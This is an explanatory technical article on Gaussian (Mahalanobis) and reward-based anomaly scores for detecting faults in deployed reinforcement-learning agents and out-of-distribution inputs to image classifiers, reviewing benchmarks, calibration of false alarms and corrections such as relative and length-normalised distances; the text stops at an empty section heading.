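# Gaussian-based and reward-based anomaly scores for detecting failures in deployed reinforcement-learning agents

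## What an anomaly score measures in a deployed agent

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Once in use, it may meet conditions that its training did not cover, such as a worn motor or a new kind of road sign, and it will keep choosing actions whether or not they are good ones.

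An anomaly score is a number that a monitor computes while the agent runs. It should be large when something departs from normal operation. Gaussian-based scores measure how far the agent's current situation is from recorded situations. Reward-based scores measure how far the agent's results fall below the level expected from past runs, a guarantee or a prediction.

### A lunar lander and its records

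*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests such monitors in LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. At each time step the agent receives a state, which is everything it observes at that moment. In LunarLander the state is eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one each for tilt and rate of turn, and two that show whether each leg touches the ground. The agent's policy, a neural network, uses the state to choose one of four actions: fire the left, main or right engine, or fire nothing. The simulator then returns a reward for that step, which is higher when the craft nears the pad slowly and upright and lower when it burns fuel or crashes. An episode is one complete attempt, which Mittag and colleagues cut off at 500 steps. The return is the sum of the episode's rewards. After 210,000 steps of training, the policy averaged a return of about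 230 over 30 episodes, which counts as solving the task.

The policy stayed frozen from then on. Mittag and colleagues fitted every monitor to thirty normal episodes, the reference data, and then introduced nine kinds of fault, each starting at step 166. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) sorts such faults by what they change. A sensory anomaly changes what the agent observes but not the world itself, so the state it receives no longer matches the true situation. A semantic anomaly changes how the world responds to actions, as a change in gravity would. Both are out-of-distribution, meaning the data come from a different distribution than the reference data.

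Real deployments similarly have records of many normal runs and few or no failures. In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to define the monitoring task under these conditions. A context, such as dry asphalt or ice, determines which states an agent can meet and how its actions change them. Each context is either normal or anomalous, and the goal is a function *p* with *p*(*c*) > *p*(*c′*) for every normal context *c* and every anomalous context *c′*. The monitor cannot observe the context and has to infer it. The recorded runs also usually cover only part of what is normal, so a harmless but unrecorded condition looks as unfamiliar as a harmful one. Müller and colleagues therefore limit the task to telling whether the agent is acting in a familiar or an unfamiliar context, and they call it a misconception that all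 anomalies are dangerous.

They also expect a monitor to react within time steps, not episodes, and to raise few false alarms, because operators stop responding to a monitor that is often wrong. They assume that no rewards are available in deployment, since computing a reward may require human supervision or costly outside measurement. They acknowledge that comparing rewards from training and deployment works well when rewards are available and only a loss of performance matters, but their definition of the task excludes reward-based scores. Many deployed systems, such as trading programs and warehouse robots with a throughput count, do log something close to a reward.

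### Unusual, worse, or about to fail

Three questions are easy to run together here: is the state unusual, is the agent doing worse, and is it about to fail?

A Gaussian score on states measures only how unusual a state is. If a gust tips the lander to an angle that appears in none of the thirty recorded episodes, the score correctly rises, even if the policy rights the craft and lands it. *OOD-RL-Bench* shows the difference between unusual data and failure more clearly. For five of its nine faults, including sensor noise and sensor dropout, Mittag and colleagues let the lander fly a normal episode and altered the recording afterwards. The policy never acted on the altered data, so the changes could not have made the landing worse. A high detection figure on those five faults is therefore evidence only that the score detects unusual data.

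A state can also look ordinary while something is wrong. One of the five faults replaces each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. Every delayed observation is a real state of a normal flight, and the best of eight detectors reached an AUROC of only 0.697 on this fault. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

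A reward-based score measures whether the agent is doing worse. In its simplest form, it is the mean return of normal episodes minus the return just observed, divided by the standard deviation of normal returns. If the lander's normal returns average 230 with a standard deviation of 40, a return of 110 scores 3. More careful versions also use the covariance of rewards within an episode, since rewards at neighbouring steps rise and fall together. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up with fifteen detectors on six tasks, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) let the rewards drift while every other recorded quantity stayed fixed. None of the fifteen detectors reads rewards, and their outputs stayed identical byte for byte. A control detector that does read rewards went from an AUROC of 0.51 at the mildest drift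 to 0.96 at the strongest. However, a reward score stays flat for as long as the agent copes, and in a task that gives most of its reward at the end, it can hardly change before the outcome is settled.

Neither score predicts whether the agent will fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) does try to predict failure, also without learning from recorded failures, by combining a measure of unfamiliar observations with a measure of uncertainty about the robot's next actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that a threshold set on successful runs can limit false alarms. But guaranteeing that the monitor catches failures, or that it stays silent during an unusual run that succeeds, requires failure data or assumptions about the anomalies. Whether an unusual input leads to failure also depends on the rest of the robot, so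 Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, propose judging such inputs by the competence of the whole robot.

### The Gaussian, the Mahalanobis distance and the threshold

A Gaussian-based monitor summarises the reference data by two quantities. The mean μ is the average state. The covariance matrix Σ is a table that holds the variance of each number in the state and, for each pair, how strongly the two vary together. For a state *x* made of *k* numbers, the multivariate Gaussian density is

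$$p(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^{k}\,|\Sigma|}}\;\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}D^{2}(x)\right),\qquad D^{2}(x)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. *D*² is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far *x* lies from the mean in units of the data's own spread in that direction. Since *x* enters the density only through *D*², ranking states by low density and ranking them by large distance give the same order, and monitors normally use *D*² itself as the anomaly score. The version in *OOD-RL-Bench* adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ before inverting it, which keeps the calculation stable when some numbers in the state barely vary or nearly duplicate one another.

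If the normal states follow the fitted Gaussian, *D*² follows the chi-squared distribution with *k* degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of *k* squared independent standard normal variables. We can then set a threshold without further data. For states described by two numbers, 95% of normal states would have a *D*² below 5.99. For the lander's eight numbers, the same cut-off would be 15.5.

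Two numbers are enough to see what the covariance contributes. Take a mean of (0, 0), both variances equal to 1, and a correlation of 0.9, as one might get from two thermometers mounted side by side, each reading expressed as a deviation from its average. The determinant is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the formula becomes

$$D^{2}=\frac{x_1^2-1.8\,x_1x_2+x_2^2}{0.19}.$$

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a straight-line distance of 2.83 units from the mean. For (2, 2), the numerator is 4 − 7.2 + 4 = 0.8 and *D*² is 4.2, which is under the cut-off; about 12% of normal readings lie further out. For (2, −2), the numerator is 4 + 7.2 + 4 = 15.2 and *D*² is 80. Two high readings mean a warm day, while one high and one low reading mean that a thermometer has broken. A monitor that ignores the correlation computes 4 + 4 = 8 for each point and flags both. Raising its threshold enough to accept the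 warm day would also make it miss the broken thermometer, because the two scores are equal.

Real states fit the Gaussian less well. Two of the lander's eight numbers can only be 0 or 1, and its height falls during nearly every episode. The percentage attached to the chi-squared cut-off is then no longer accurate, and the usual remedy is to keep *D*² as the score but set the threshold from held-out normal data. Dropping the Gaussian shape has had mixed results. In the six-task comparison by Mittag and colleagues, a kernel density estimate, which builds the density up from the individual recorded states, beat the Mahalanobis score on LunarLander (AUROC 0.816 against 0.753) but did much worse on a simulated humanoid with 45 numbers in its state (0.666 against 0.959). A crude shape with few parameters seems to work better than a flexible one when the state has many dimensions and there are few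 normal episodes.

The vector *x* can be the state or a feature vector, which is the set of numbers that a late layer of the agent's network computes from its input. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) fitted Gaussians to such features, one for each action. Müller and colleagues criticized this as a traditional anomaly detector that happened to get its data from an agent. That description of the mechanism is hard to dispute, because a score computed from one vector at a time would stay the same for each vector if the order of the episode were shuffled.

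### False alarms per step and per episode

A false-alarm rate means little without the period it refers to. In the six-task comparison, Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds at the 95th percentile of scores on held-out normal episodes, and the Mahalanobis score raised an alarm on 5.1% of normal steps. Four of the six tasks run for 1,000 steps. At 5% per step, a normal episode of that length contains about 50 false alarms. If steps were independent, the chance of an episode with no false alarms would be 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 5 in 10²³.

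An operator would more likely ask for something like a 1% chance of any false alarm in the whole episode. If steps were independent, that would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.001% per step, since 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 is just under 0.01. But a lander with an odd tilt at one step still has it at the next, so false alarms come in bunches, and the chance of at least one is lower than this calculation implies. However the steps depend on each other, a 0.001% rate keeps that chance at or below 1%, because it cannot exceed the sum of the 1,000 per-step chances.

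Finding that threshold is harder, because thirty episodes of at most 500 steps contain at most 15,000 states, far too few to estimate the score that only one normal state in 100,000 exceeds. The chi-squared formula still gives a value, but that value comes from the extreme tail of the fitted Gaussian, where there are no data to check it.

One way around this problem is to calibrate the threshold on whole episodes. One of the rules in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* records the highest score of each normal episode and sets the threshold at a high quantile of those maxima. This is a form of conformal calibration, which uses only the ranks of scores on held-out normal data and needs no Gaussian. If a new normal episode comes from the same source as 30 recorded ones, the chance that its maximum exceeds all of theirs is at most 1 in 31, about 3.2%. Guaranteeing at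 most 1% takes at least 99 recorded episodes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* points out that the guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration episodes, so any particular set may give a somewhat higher or lower rate. Where normal scores rise and fall during an episode, the threshold can vary too. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) changes it from step to step and still bounds false alarms per episode. Even an episode may be too short a unit for monitors that watch rewards over a longer time, and *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) limits the chance of a false alarm over a run of many episodes.

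### Measures of detection quality

AUROC is the most common metric in this literature, partly because it requires no threshold. That is also its main weakness, since an operator has to choose a threshold. The results for four of the eight detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench*, averaged over the nine faults, show how little a ranking by AUROC helps identify the best detector for deployment. The third column gives the share of normal steps that would raise an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of anomalous steps.

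| Anomaly score | AUROC | False alarms per step at 95% detection | Mean detection delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a learned model that predicts the next state | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Statistics over a rolling window of states | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |

The detector with the best AUROC took 272 of a possible 334 steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in the held-out normal data. Anomalous scores were mostly higher than normal ones at the same step, but they rarely exceeded that threshold. In the six-task comparison, the same kind of detector used a 95th-percentile threshold and took 12.5 steps. The tasks and faults also differed, but the threshold probably explains much of the faster detection.

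An AUROC also depends on which normal cases go into it. A common design, which *DEEDEE* (2025) follows on three simulated control tasks, introduces an anomaly partway through an episode, then counts earlier steps as normal and later ones as anomalous. Under that design, a score that drifts upward in every episode will appear to detect anomalies. Mittag and colleagues measured this effect by applying such labels to fault-free lander episodes. Five of the eight detectors, including the Mahalanobis score, still reached AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68, and a sixth reached 0.81. The AUROCs in the table avoid this problem because they compare each score with the score at the same step of a fault-free twin episode.

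Accuracy on a balanced test set is the share of cases that the monitor classifies correctly when half are normal and half are anomalous. It is calculated at a specific threshold, but it doesn't account for how rare anomalies are. A monitor that catches 90% of anomalous states and flags 10% of normal ones has an accuracy of 90%. If one state in 1,000 is anomalous in deployment, this monitor will raise 90 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones over 100,000 states, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real.

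Detection delay, the time between the start of a change and the alarm, favors monitors that raise alarms often. With independent steps and a 5% false-alarm rate, a purely random score would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps on average. At the same rate, the Mahalanobis score took longer, averaging 53.1 steps in the six-task comparison, probably because its alarms cluster, with long gaps between them, or because some faults lower the score. Average delays also combine late alarms with missing ones, because both benchmarks assign the maximum delay to episodes without an alarm.

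None of these figures accounts for the consequences of acting on an alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated these for simulated robot arms whose monitor stops an attempt and restarts it. Stopping an attempt that would fail saves time, but stopping one that would succeed wastes time on a reset and a second try. Because most attempts succeed, the wasted time adds up quickly. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worse than no monitor if it interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful episodes. The real monitors passed conventional detection and timing measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but when the time saved and wasted was counted, they did not beat having no monitor in any of 15 comparisons. Every failure in that data was an attempt that ran out of time, which does little harm, so many more false alarms would be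 justified for a robot that could break something.

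## Gaussian scores on the features of image classifiers

Monitors that use an agent's features borrow their method from image classification. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns every picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat, ship or truck, even when the picture shows something that was not in its training data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score that flags such pictures and works on any trained classifier. Zhang and colleagues later adapted the score by replacing the classes with an agent's actions.

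### One Gaussian per class

The method starts from the feature vector *f*, which the network computes just before its output layer. For each class *c*, Lee and colleagues average the feature vectors of the training images in that class to get a mean μ_c. They then subtract from every training vector the mean of its own class and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. Each class therefore has its own centre, but all classes share one pattern of spread. The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

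$$S(f)=\min_{c}\,(f-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c).$$

In one test, Lee and colleagues used a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with photographs of house numbers as the anomalies. The score reached an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.899 for the simplest alternative, the network's highest class probability. ODIN, a more refined method based on class probabilities, reached 0.967. They then shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score, which separated normal from anomalous images more clearly, and combined scores from several layers in a weighted sum. Together, these changes raised the AUROC to 0.991.

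However, they chose the weights and the size of the shift using 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images of the anomaly being tested, which an operator with no recorded failures cannot do. When they instead tuned on normal images altered to fool the classifier, the AUROC for detecting house numbers with a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, fell from 0.984 to 0.844. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tuned the same kind of detector on house numbers and tested it on photographs of scenes. Its AUROC was 0.434, which is worse than chance, compared with 0.982 when they tuned it on scenes. For a monitor without examples of failure, the plain score's 0.939 is the more realistic figure.

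### What the softmax output implies

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussians by the form of the classifier's output layer. A softmax layer turns features into class probabilities using learned weights *w_c* and offsets *b_c*:

$$P(c\mid f)=\frac{\exp(w_c^{\top}f+b_c)}{\sum_{j}\exp(w_j^{\top}f+b_j)}.$$

Suppose that the features of each class do follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c and the shared covariance Σ, and that class *c* makes up a fraction π_c of the data. The logarithm of that fraction times the density is, up to a constant,

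$$\log\pi_c-\tfrac12 f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f+\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f-\tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

The second term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we divide by the sum over classes to get a probability. The remaining terms give exactly a softmax with weights *w_c* = Σ⁻¹μ_c and biases *b_c* = log π_c − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c. If each class had its own covariance, the second term would differ between classes and not cancel.

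Softmax class probabilities do not imply that the features of each class are Gaussian. If the class densities are proportional to *h*(*f*) exp(*w_c*ᵀ*f*), where *h* is the same function for all classes, then *h* cancels and the class probabilities are a softmax. Gaussian densities correspond to one of infinitely many choices of *h*, and Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might also follow" a Gaussian distribution.

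An anomaly score depends on the part that cancels. With a single feature and two equally common classes with means −1 and 1 and variance 1, the softmax at *f* = 10 gives the second class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²⁰), which is almost 1, even though the squared distance to the nearest mean is 81. Training a network to output correct class probabilities does nothing to make its features Gaussian that far from the means. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the softmax. That is good evidence that the means are in the right places, but it does not test the shape of the spread around them.

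### Testing the shared covariance

Kamoi and Kobayashi thought it implausible that all classes share the same covariance. A softmax layer compares a feature vector with each class by an inner product, which depends heavily on direction, so the classes tend to stretch from the origin like spokes. Clusters that stretch in different directions have different covariances. A small network with two features, trained on handwritten digits, showed this pattern clearly.

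To find out why the score works anyway, they split it up by direction. The principal components of the features are perpendicular directions sorted by how much the data vary along them. If λ_i is the variance along direction *i* and *y_i* is the deviation from the mean along it, then

$$D^{2}=\sum_i \frac{y_i^{2}}{\lambda_i},$$

and we can compute the sum over any subset of directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi did this for a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, again with house numbers as the anomalies. They also trained a simple classifier on each subset.

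| Directions used | Classification accuracy | AUROC on house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| The 9 with the most variance | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| The other 503 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

Nine directions hold everything needed to classify the images. The other 503 allow only 20.5% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, yet they detect house numbers as well as the full set does. They can matter this much because dividing by λ_i makes a small deviation count heavily in directions where normal images hardly vary. Kamoi and Kobayashi also fitted a single Gaussian to all the training images, ignoring their classes, and it too reached 0.939. The ten class means therefore contributed nothing to detection in this test, so the link to the softmax cannot be why the score works.

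### Inputs close to the training data

House numbers look very different from photographs of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-10 images are harder to detect as anomalies for a network trained on CIFAR-100, because both sets contain everyday photographs and differ mainly in their classes. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.749 on this task for the score with class means and only 0.529 for the single Gaussian. The equivalence that Kamoi and Kobayashi found therefore does not extend to anomalies of this kind.

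Ren and colleagues also split the distance by direction. In the 120 directions with the most variance, the anomalous images had larger distances than the normal ones. In the remaining directions, the two groups had similar average distances, but those directions made up a large part of the total distance.

A short calculation shows the damage this does. Suppose the features have *k* independent directions and an anomaly differs from normal data only in the first, by δ standard deviations. Each direction contributes a squared standard normal variable to a normal input's score, with mean 1 and variance 2. A normal input's score therefore has mean *k* and variance 2*k*. The anomaly's score has mean *k* + δ² and variance 2*k* + 4δ². When *k* is large, both scores are roughly Gaussian, and

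$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^{2}}{2\sqrt{k+\delta^{2}}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The gap between the two means stays at δ² however many directions there are, while the noise grows with the square root of *k*.

Ren and colleagues simulated a case like this with 1,024 features. Two normal classes had their centres at −1 and 1 in the first feature and the same centre in all the others, with a standard deviation of 0.25 throughout. The anomalies were centred at −3 and 3 in the first feature, which is 8 standard deviations from the nearest class. On that feature alone, the groups hardly overlap. When all 1,024 features are used, the average score is 1,024 for normal inputs and 1,088 for anomalies. The formula then gives an AUROC of 0.834, and the simulation gave 0.831. With only 11 features, the formula gives more than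 0.999.

Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without class labels:

$$R(f)=\min_c\left[(f-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c)\right]-(f-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(f-\mu_0),$$

where μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of the whole training set. In the simulation, the class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian are identical in the 1,023 shared features, so those terms cancel. In the first feature, the overall variance is 1.0625, made up of 1 from the distance between the class centres and 0.0625 from the spread within each class. Normal inputs now average 1 − 1 = 0 and anomalies average 65 − 8.5 = 56.5, with no noise from the other features. The simulated AUROC was 1.

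The subtraction also removes evidence that an input is anomalous. If an input is normal in the first feature but 8 standard deviations off in the second, the deviation adds 64 to both distances, so the relative score stays near zero. The directions that made it possible to detect house numbers hold little information about the class, so the relative score is likely to discount much of the evidence they provided.

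On real data, the gains depended on the network. The genomics test in the table below uses 250-letter DNA sequences and treats ten classes of bacteria as normal and sixty others as anomalous. The intent test uses requests to a software assistant and treats those outside its supported topics as anomalous. A pre-trained network has learned from a large general data set, and fine-tuning trains it further on the normal data for the task.

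| Test | Network | Plain score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Trained from scratch | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| Genomics | Trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| Intent | Pre-trained only | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| Intent | Pre-trained and fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Pre-trained and fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 |

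The genomics gain is nearly 16 points, though the plain score was barely better than chance. For the two fine-tuned networks in the table, the relative score was slightly worse than the plain one. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the shared directions, which would leave little to subtract. Fine-tuning did not help everywhere. On genomics, a fine-tuned network still reached only 0.559 with the plain score, compared with 0.720 with the relative one.

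The plain score also worked less well on the genomics network as the network improved. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the plain score's AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative score improved along with the accuracy. A good result for the plain score at one point in training is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the same network later.

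### Feature length and other corrections

More recent work has traced many of the plain score's failures to the length of the feature vectors. Nearly all vectors drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian have about the same length. With 1,024 independent standard normal features, for example, the length is about 32 with a standard deviation of only 0.7. In *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), the feature vectors of SwinV2, a strong classifier, varied in length far more than the fitted Gaussians allow, both within and between classes. The classes also differed in their covariance. Images with short feature vectors received low anomaly scores whether they were normal or not. Black or other single-colour images tend to produce short vectors, so the monitor often accepted them as normal.

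Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its own length before fitting the Gaussians and again before scoring. This operation is not linear, and it changes the ranking. Dividing all vectors by the same number would leave the ranking unchanged, because the Mahalanobis distance stays the same when all the data undergo the same invertible linear transformation. Zozoulenko, Cass and Gonon (2025) proved this invariance for a much more general version of the distance in *Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection*.

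They tested 44 classifiers on five sets of anomalous images. Each classifier was trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their main measure is the share of anomalous images that the monitor misses when its threshold raises false alarms on 5% of normal images. Researchers call this the false-positive rate because they count normal images as the positives.

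| Score, averaged over 44 classifiers | Anomalies missed, raw features | Anomalies missed, unit-length features |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Relative | 41.8% | 38.9% |

On raw features, the relative Mahalanobis distance beats the plain distance by less than one point, and on unit-length features the plain distance is clearly better. The relative distance is therefore no longer the obvious default, at least for large image classifiers. On ResNet-50, an older network, using the relative distance instead of the plain one raised the missed share from 49.5% to 62.5% even on raw features.

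Scaling features to unit length improved the plain Gaussian score on 41 of the 44 classifiers. Two of the three exceptions came from a training recipe that already produced feature lengths close to those expected under a Gaussian. For one of these two, the missed share rose from 25.7% to 28.3%.

The right amount of rescaling seems to depend on the network. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) divided each vector by its length raised to a power β, where β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 gives unit length. They searched from −2 to 2 and found that the best value varied widely between networks and between sets of anomalies. Their rule for choosing β, which uses only normal data, lowered the plain score's missed share over twelve classifiers to 35.3%, from 37.2% on raw features and 36.0% at unit length. These gains are much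 smaller than those Müller and Hein reported, probably because the two papers tested different sets of classifiers.

Janiak and colleagues also tested which directions matter, a question on which Kamoi and Kobayashi had reached the opposite result from Ren and colleagues. Some networks needed only the few directions with the most variance, while one did best using mainly those with the least. The answer evidently depends on the network as well as on how close the anomalies are, so a monitor that discards directions by a fixed rule could lose the useful ones.

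Another correction uses the distances to all the class means. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, observed that a normal image lies close to one class mean and far from all the others, whereas an anomalous image tends to be fairly far from every mean. They compute the score on unit-length features and add the variance of these distances to it, and they report the best results of any method they compared on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their explanation assumes that the class means are equally far apart, which requires at least 999 features for 1,000 classes. The effect is weaker in one of their networks, which has only 768.

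### What remains difficult

Anomalies close to the training data are still the hardest case. On SSB-hard, one of the five sets in Müller and Hein's test, SwinV2 missed 81.4% of anomalous images with raw features and 62.0% with features scaled to unit length. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix instead of keeping it fixed, and raised the plain score's average AUROC from 0.688 to 0.798 over four tests with anomalies close to the training data.

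Some apparent failures come from the test itself. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a document test in which the supposedly anomalous class had been part of the training data. The plain score reached an AUROC of only 0.555 because it correctly treated those documents as familiar. After Balachandran removed the class and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.937. A check for this mistake flagged one of 24 standard pairs of data sets, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Balachandran attributes that result to the difficulty of the pair rather than contamination, so the failure that Ren and colleagues analysed still looks genuine.

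Other failures come from the features themselves, and rescaling their lengths doesn't fix them. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) considers classifiers trained on a single narrow kind of image, whose features vary in only a few directions. An anomaly may then show up in directions where the network has removed almost all variation. Dividing by the tiny variance would in principle magnify the anomaly's deviation, but monitors add a small constant to each variance, which limits this. Suppose a direction has variance 0.0001 and an anomaly deviates by 0.1, or 10 standard deviations. Without the constant, this deviation would add 100 to the score, but with a constant of 0.01 it adds 0.99, about as much as an ordinary deviation in any other direction.

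The constant is hardest to avoid when reference data are scarce. A covariance matrix fitted to 60 feature vectors captures variation in at most 59 directions, so with several hundred features it has no inverse. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) finds that the score performs poorly with 60 examples of text requests and proposes covariance estimators designed for samples with far fewer examples than features.

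## Atari agents: one Gaussian for each action

An agent that picks each move from a short fixed list has a policy much like an image classifier. Its network takes in a picture, computes a feature vector and ends in a layer with one output per action, just as a classifier's last layer has one output per class. Zhang and colleagues used this similarity in their 2021 preprint to apply the Mahalanobis score to agents that play Atari video games from the screen. The journal version, *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), named the method MDX, added a way of setting the threshold that needs no Gaussian, and extended the tests to classical control tasks and driving.

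### From the screen to a score

A typical Atari agent receives the last four screen images, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, so its state holds 28,224 numbers. The covariance matrix would have almost 400 million distinct entries, too many to estimate from any recording of normal play. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the features from the policy network's last hidden layer, which number 512 in many such networks. They keep only the 50 principal components with the most variance.

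They then sort the recorded states by action and compute a mean μ_a and a covariance matrix Σ_a for each action *a*. A new state with the reduced feature vector *f* receives the score

$$S(f)=\min_{a}\,(f-\mu_a)^{\top}\Sigma_a^{-1}(f-\mu_a),$$

and at the 5% level the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds 67.5. A chi-squared variable with 50 degrees of freedom exceeds that value 5% of the time.

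The reduction makes each covariance matrix much easier to estimate, because it leaves 1,275 distinct entries instead of the 131,328 needed for 512 features. But if a strange state differs from normal ones only in the discarded directions, its reduced feature vector lies among the normal ones and its score stays low. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's test on house numbers, the directions with the least variance provided most of the evidence of an anomaly, and a monitor that kept only the few directions with the most variance did worse.

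Sorting states by action is less natural than sorting pictures by class. People label the pictures, and a cat looks different from a truck, whereas the action labels come from the policy, and two actions can occur on nearly identical screens. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, using four actions: move left, move right, fire and do nothing. Firing launches the ball but has no effect while the ball is in play, so the states in which the agent fires may look just like those in which it does nothing.

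Zhang and colleagues also give each action its own covariance matrix, whereas Lee and colleagues used one matrix for all classes. Separate matrices suit clusters that stretch in different directions, but they lose the connection to the softmax, and each must be estimated from less data. If the agent chose an action in only 200 independent recorded states, the fit would pick up chance variation in that sample. Even with perfectly Gaussian features, new states of that action would then have an average squared distance of 67.6 from the fitted Gaussian, compared with 50 from the true one, and nearly half of them would lie beyond the cut-off. With 10,000 recorded states, the average is 50.3 and the error is negligible.

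### The smallest distance is not chi-squared

The preprint includes an attempted proof that the score *S*, the smallest of the squared distances, follows a chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom. This claim is false even if every action's features are exactly Gaussian and the monitor has the correct means and covariances.

Take a normal state that belongs to action *c*. Its squared distance *D*²_c to its own action's Gaussian does follow the chi-squared distribution. The score is the minimum over all actions, including *c*, so it can equal *D*²_c or fall below it, but never exceed it. It follows that

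$$P(S>67.5)\;\le\;P(D_c^{2}>67.5)=0.05.$$

The false-alarm rate is therefore at most the nominal 5%, and it equals 5% only if no other action's Gaussian is closer at any of the states that would have raised an alarm.

For example, if two actions have means of 0 and 2 on a single feature, each with a standard deviation of 1, the 5% cut-off is a distance of 1.96. States of the first action fall below −1.96 in 2.5% of cases and above 1.96 in another 2.5%. Those above 1.96 are close to the second action's mean, so they raise an alarm only beyond 3.96, which almost never happens. The false-alarm rate is therefore about 2.5%, half the nominal 5%.

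With 50 features and separate covariances, the gap can be far larger. Suppose two actions have the same mean, but the second has 1.5 times the variance of the first in every direction. Any state's squared distance to the wider Gaussian is then its squared distance to the narrower one divided by 1.5. A state of the first action raises an alarm only if its squared distance from its own Gaussian exceeds 101, which happens for only about 3 states in 100,000. If the agent takes the second action in 10% of states, 5% of those states raise false alarms and almost none of the others do, so the overall rate is about 0.5%. The detector can also miss anomalies for the same reason. A foreign state at a squared distance of 90 from the narrower Gaussian is well past the cut-off, but it scores 60 and raises no alarm.

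This happens because the Mahalanobis distance leaves out the Gaussian density's factor 1/√|Σ_a|, which is smaller for wider Gaussians. The factor is the same for all classes if they share a covariance matrix, but with separate matrices, the action with the smallest distance may not be the one under which the state is most probable. In the example, a typical state of the first action is closer to the second action's Gaussian but somewhat more probable under the first.

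If the features are not Gaussian, even the upper bound is no longer guaranteed. Features with long tails can raise more false alarms than the nominal number, while a feature spread evenly over a limited range never lies more than 1.73 standard deviations from its mean, so a 1.96 cut-off would never raise one. Whatever the features' distribution, the squared distance averages almost exactly 50 over the states used for the fit, if each state is measured from its own action's Gaussian. That average alone guarantees only that no more than 74% of those states exceed 67.5, far above the 5% the operator asked for. The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful because the hidden layers of such networks commonly set every negative value to zero, so many features pile up at zero with a tail on one side.

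### Fitting only the tightest states

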